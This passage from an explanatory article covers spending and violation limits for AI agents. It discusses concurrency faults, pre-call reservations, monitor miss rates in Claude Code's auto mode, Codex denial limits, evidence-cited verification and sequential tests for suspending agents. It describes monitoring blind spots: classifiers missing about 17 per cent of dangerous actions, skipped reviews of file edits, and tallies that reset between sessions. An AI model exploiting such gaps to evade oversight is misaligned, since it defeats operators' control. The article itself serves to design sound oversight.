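The numbers are rough because a second person who sorted the reports agreed only moderately with Khan (κ = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and many reports fit more than one cause.

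In the most expensive incident, a user reported about 2,150 dollars in unintended spending. Another user spent 235 dollars in four days when Claude Code got stuck repeatedly compacting its conversation.

None of the eight categories is about a model miscounting its own spending, so replacing the model's tally with software still leaves plenty of other ways to overspend. These projects rarely ask a model to track its spending, however, so the lack of such a category doesn't show that models count well.

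### A four-line counter and a concurrency fault

A simple program is enough to keep a single agent within budget. Khan tested a four-line counter that estimates the most a call could cost and refuses the call if that amount would exceed the budget. None of the 30 runs went over budget. Khan's own 1,180-line library did no better.

A counter that works for one agent can fail when several share a budget. In Khan's experiment, three helpers shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units, but the program allowed for up to 31 per call. In the faulty version, each helper checked the tally, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and spent 69 units in total. This is a concurrency fault, in which each step is correct but the steps overlap in time.

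| Arrangement | Budget | Calls made | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tally, cost recorded after the call | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared tally with lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock fixes the fault by letting only one helper at a time check the tally and reserve money. The first helper reserves 31 units, which leaves 29, so the program blocks the other two. Two calls would have cost 46 units, which is within the budget, but the program can't determine this in advance. Splitting the budget is even more restrictive here, because each helper gets 20 units and none can reserve 31.

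The model settings made the 30 runs nearly identical, so the "30 of 30" result demonstrates how the fault works but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice. Khan wrote the library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject code that copies a budget or spends it twice, so the faulty program won't compile. This protects programmers who forget the lock, but a correctly locked counter in another language is just as accurate.

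Violation tallies can have the same fault. If two monitors both read a total of 18, add one and store 19, one violation goes uncounted. To prevent this, the database has to perform each addition as one indivisible step.

Some newer systems build reservations into their design. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software that separates a preliminary check, which sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which records the maximum a call could use before it starts. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a helper's allowance from the main agent's budget, so that the two can't spend the same money. Bugs in an earlier version sometimes allowed the main agent's allowance to increase when the budget was split, and allowed runs to continue after the dollar budget was exhausted.

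### Checking before or after an action

A counter that checks before an action permits it only if

spent so far + reserved for other calls + most this call could cost ≤ limit.

A counter that records the cost of each call afterwards can only check whether the amount already spent is below the limit. The last call may push the total over the limit by up to that call's full cost, and if several calls are running at once, their excess costs add up.

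In another of Khan's experiments, an agent kept retrying a failing task under a cap of 2 cents. Two existing tools added up the cost after each call, and both let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs. One of them, the proxy LiteLLM, can't determine a call's cost until the reply arrives. Three other tools limited the number of steps instead of the money, and the agent overspent every time with those too. Khan's library checked before each call, and the agent never exceeded the cap.

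Commercial products also check limits between steps. In a demonstration of Anthropic's session budgets, Avilla set a cap of 10 cents, and the session stopped at 12. Docker's agent software checks limits between turns, according to its *Budget* documentation, where a sample message shows a run that used 3.12 cents of a 3-cent budget. The software checks time limits the same way, so it won't interrupt a call that has already started.

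An overshoot of 2 cents is 20 per cent of a 10-cent cap, but it hardly matters for a cap of 50 dollars. But if the agent is making payments or sending messages that contain customer details, the last action may be the harmful one, so the check has to happen before the action. A reviewer who reads yesterday's log can suspend the agent only after its 20th violation, while a classifier that judges every call in advance may be able to block that violation.

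A program that checks the budget before each call has to set aside more than most calls will use. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost and returned the unused part after each call. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of 5 cents, the program completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. Having the provider count a call's tokens beforehand made the reservation almost exact, but added about one to two seconds per call. Reasoning models are harder to budget for because their hidden reasoning can use 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible answer, and a limit on the answer's length may not cover it.

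### What software can't count by itself

Even a tally of spending depends on information from elsewhere. Khan simulated a provider that reported only a fifth of the tokens it billed for. All 1,000 sessions went over budget, by 138 per cent on average. Comparing the tally with the actual bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23 per cent. Docker's software can also undercount, because it adds nothing to the cost total for a model whose price it doesn't know, though it displays a warning.

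Counting violations requires judging which actions are violations. Claude Code's limits of three blocks in a row and 20 per session, for example, depend on which actions its classifier blocks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

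With that miss rate and no false blocks, the 20th block would come at about the 24th dangerous action. The rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could reasonably be between 9 and 30 per cent, which would put the 20th block between the 22nd and the 29th dangerous action. In a later Anthropic test, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study. At that rate, the 20th block would come at about the 22nd or 23rd command.

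False blocks also count towards the limit. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so a very long session could reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, even if none were dangerous. False blocks are much less likely to trigger the rule about three blocks in a row, even in a long session, unless the agent keeps retrying a harmless action that the classifier blocks each time.

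Duplicates cause trouble when a program can count requests but can't detect their effects. If a booking service doesn't reply clearly, the agent may not know whether it has made a booking. Zhu and colleagues created this situation in 12 of their tasks. Agents completed the task in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. In 235 of the 310 runs where the unclear reply appeared, the agents neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried.

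A program can cautiously count every request with an uncertain outcome as a success, though the total may then be too high. *Agent libOS* takes this approach, counting the maximum when it has no better measurement. Giving each booking its own number is more accurate, because the booking service can then recognise a retry by its repeated number. But these numbers can't be used to decide whether two messages about the same customer are one violation or two.

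A tally can also reset between sessions. Docker's budget covers all the messages in one session and resets for the next. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't count earlier spending when a program resumes a session, and restarts the budget when the user clears the conversation. These rules make sense for limiting one piece of work, but a company that wants to limit an agent to 20 violations a month needs a single tally for that agent that carries over between sessions and restarts.

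The company also has to decide whether several agents share one limit. In Docker's software, agents that use the same named budget spend from the same total. Ten agents with separate 50-dollar budgets could spend 500 dollars without any of them exceeding its limit. For a limit on violations, separate tallies would show which agent keeps making mistakes, but the company would need a shared tally to enforce a combined limit of 20.

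### Letting the model label and software add

Claude Code combines a model and a counter in the simplest way, with the model classifying and the counter keeping the tally. The only remaining errors are the classifier's, but reducing its false positives can increase its false negatives, and vice versa.

Anthropic uses a quick filter first and asks for step-by-step reasoning only about the actions the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. With the reasoning step, false blocks fell to 0.4 per cent, but misses rose to 17 per cent. With the filter alone, a session would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions. Few users would tolerate that, so the extra misses may be worth accepting, but the threshold should allow for them.

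This design also uses extra time and tokens on every action the classifier reviews. Claude Code reduces this overhead by skipping the classifier for actions such as reading files and editing them within the project, so the tally can't include any violations among those actions.

### Numbering the log

A good summary by the model cites the entry number of each violation, so a reviewer can correct a single label without recounting the whole log.

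*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version called Sauron. It gives every message and tool call an identifier, and a model uses these to judge whether an agent met each requirement on a list. The program accepts a judgement only if it cites evidence that a separate check has compared with the original record. In tests, Sauron detected 97 per cent of deliberately inserted failures and flagged 2 per cent of unaltered runs.

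These tests asked about individual requirements, so they don't show how accurate a total count of violations would be. Checking is also expensive, at about 3 dollars a run with GPT-5.6 Sol (298 dollars for 100 runs). A typical run had 53 recorded events, and the model judged an average of 26 requirements per run. A company could afford this for disputed cases or for an agent close to its limit, but perhaps not for every daily log.

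If Sauron runs out of time or tokens, it marks the remaining requirements as unmet. A violation counter with the same default would count undecided entries as violations, while the opposite default would leave some violations out. It would be better to report undecided entries separately, for example as "17 violations and 4 undecided".

### Adding a margin

Margins are easy to program, but the early suspensions they cause interrupt useful work and often hand the decision to a person, as Claude Code does. In Anthropic's study, the paid testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the classifier. They also became less careful, catching about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. A lower threshold therefore improves safety only if the person who takes over examines the case properly.

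A margin also can't fix a missing counter or a concurrency fault. If ten helpers can each make a call before any of them records its cost, the margin has to cover all ten calls.

### Using evidence instead of an exact number

Often a company wants to know whether the agent is breaking the rule too often, rather than whether it has reached its 20th violation, and a long record can show this without an exact total. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, interrupts a turn after three consecutive denials, or after ten denials in the last 50 reviews. A few false denials spread over a very long turn won't trigger an interruption, whereas they eventually would under a limit on the total.

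A sequential test is a more formal version. Abraham Wald developed the standard method during the Second World War to inspect goods without testing a fixed number of them. Suppose a monitor flags 1 per cent of a well-behaved agent's actions and 5 per cent of a badly behaved agent's. After each action, a program updates a running score:

- for a flagged action, it adds ln(0.05 / 0.01) = 1.61;
- for any other action, it adds ln(0.95 / 0.99) = −0.041.

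The score is the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the record if the agent is behaving badly divided by its probability if the agent is behaving well. If the company suspends the agent when the ratio reaches 100, which is a score of 4.61, the chance that it ever suspends a well-behaved agent is at most 1 per cent, however long the agent runs. Three flags in quick succession at the start of a run are enough to suspend an agent, and so are four flags within the first 48 actions. With a limit of 20 flags, by contrast, the company would suspend a well-behaved agent after about 2,000 actions on average.

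The guarantee depends on the two rates. If unusual but harmless work raises the flag rate to 3 per cent, the score rises by about 0.008 per action on average, and the company will probably suspend the agent within several hundred actions. The test also assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout. If a broken tool starts causing violations after a long clean period, the score will have fallen far below zero, so the alarm will come late. A common remedy is to stop the score from falling below zero, but this makes false alarms more likely in long runs.

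A sequential test can't enforce a contract or law that specifies 20 violations, because it never establishes that there were exactly 20. The company could still use it to decide when an expensive check of the numbered log is worthwhile.
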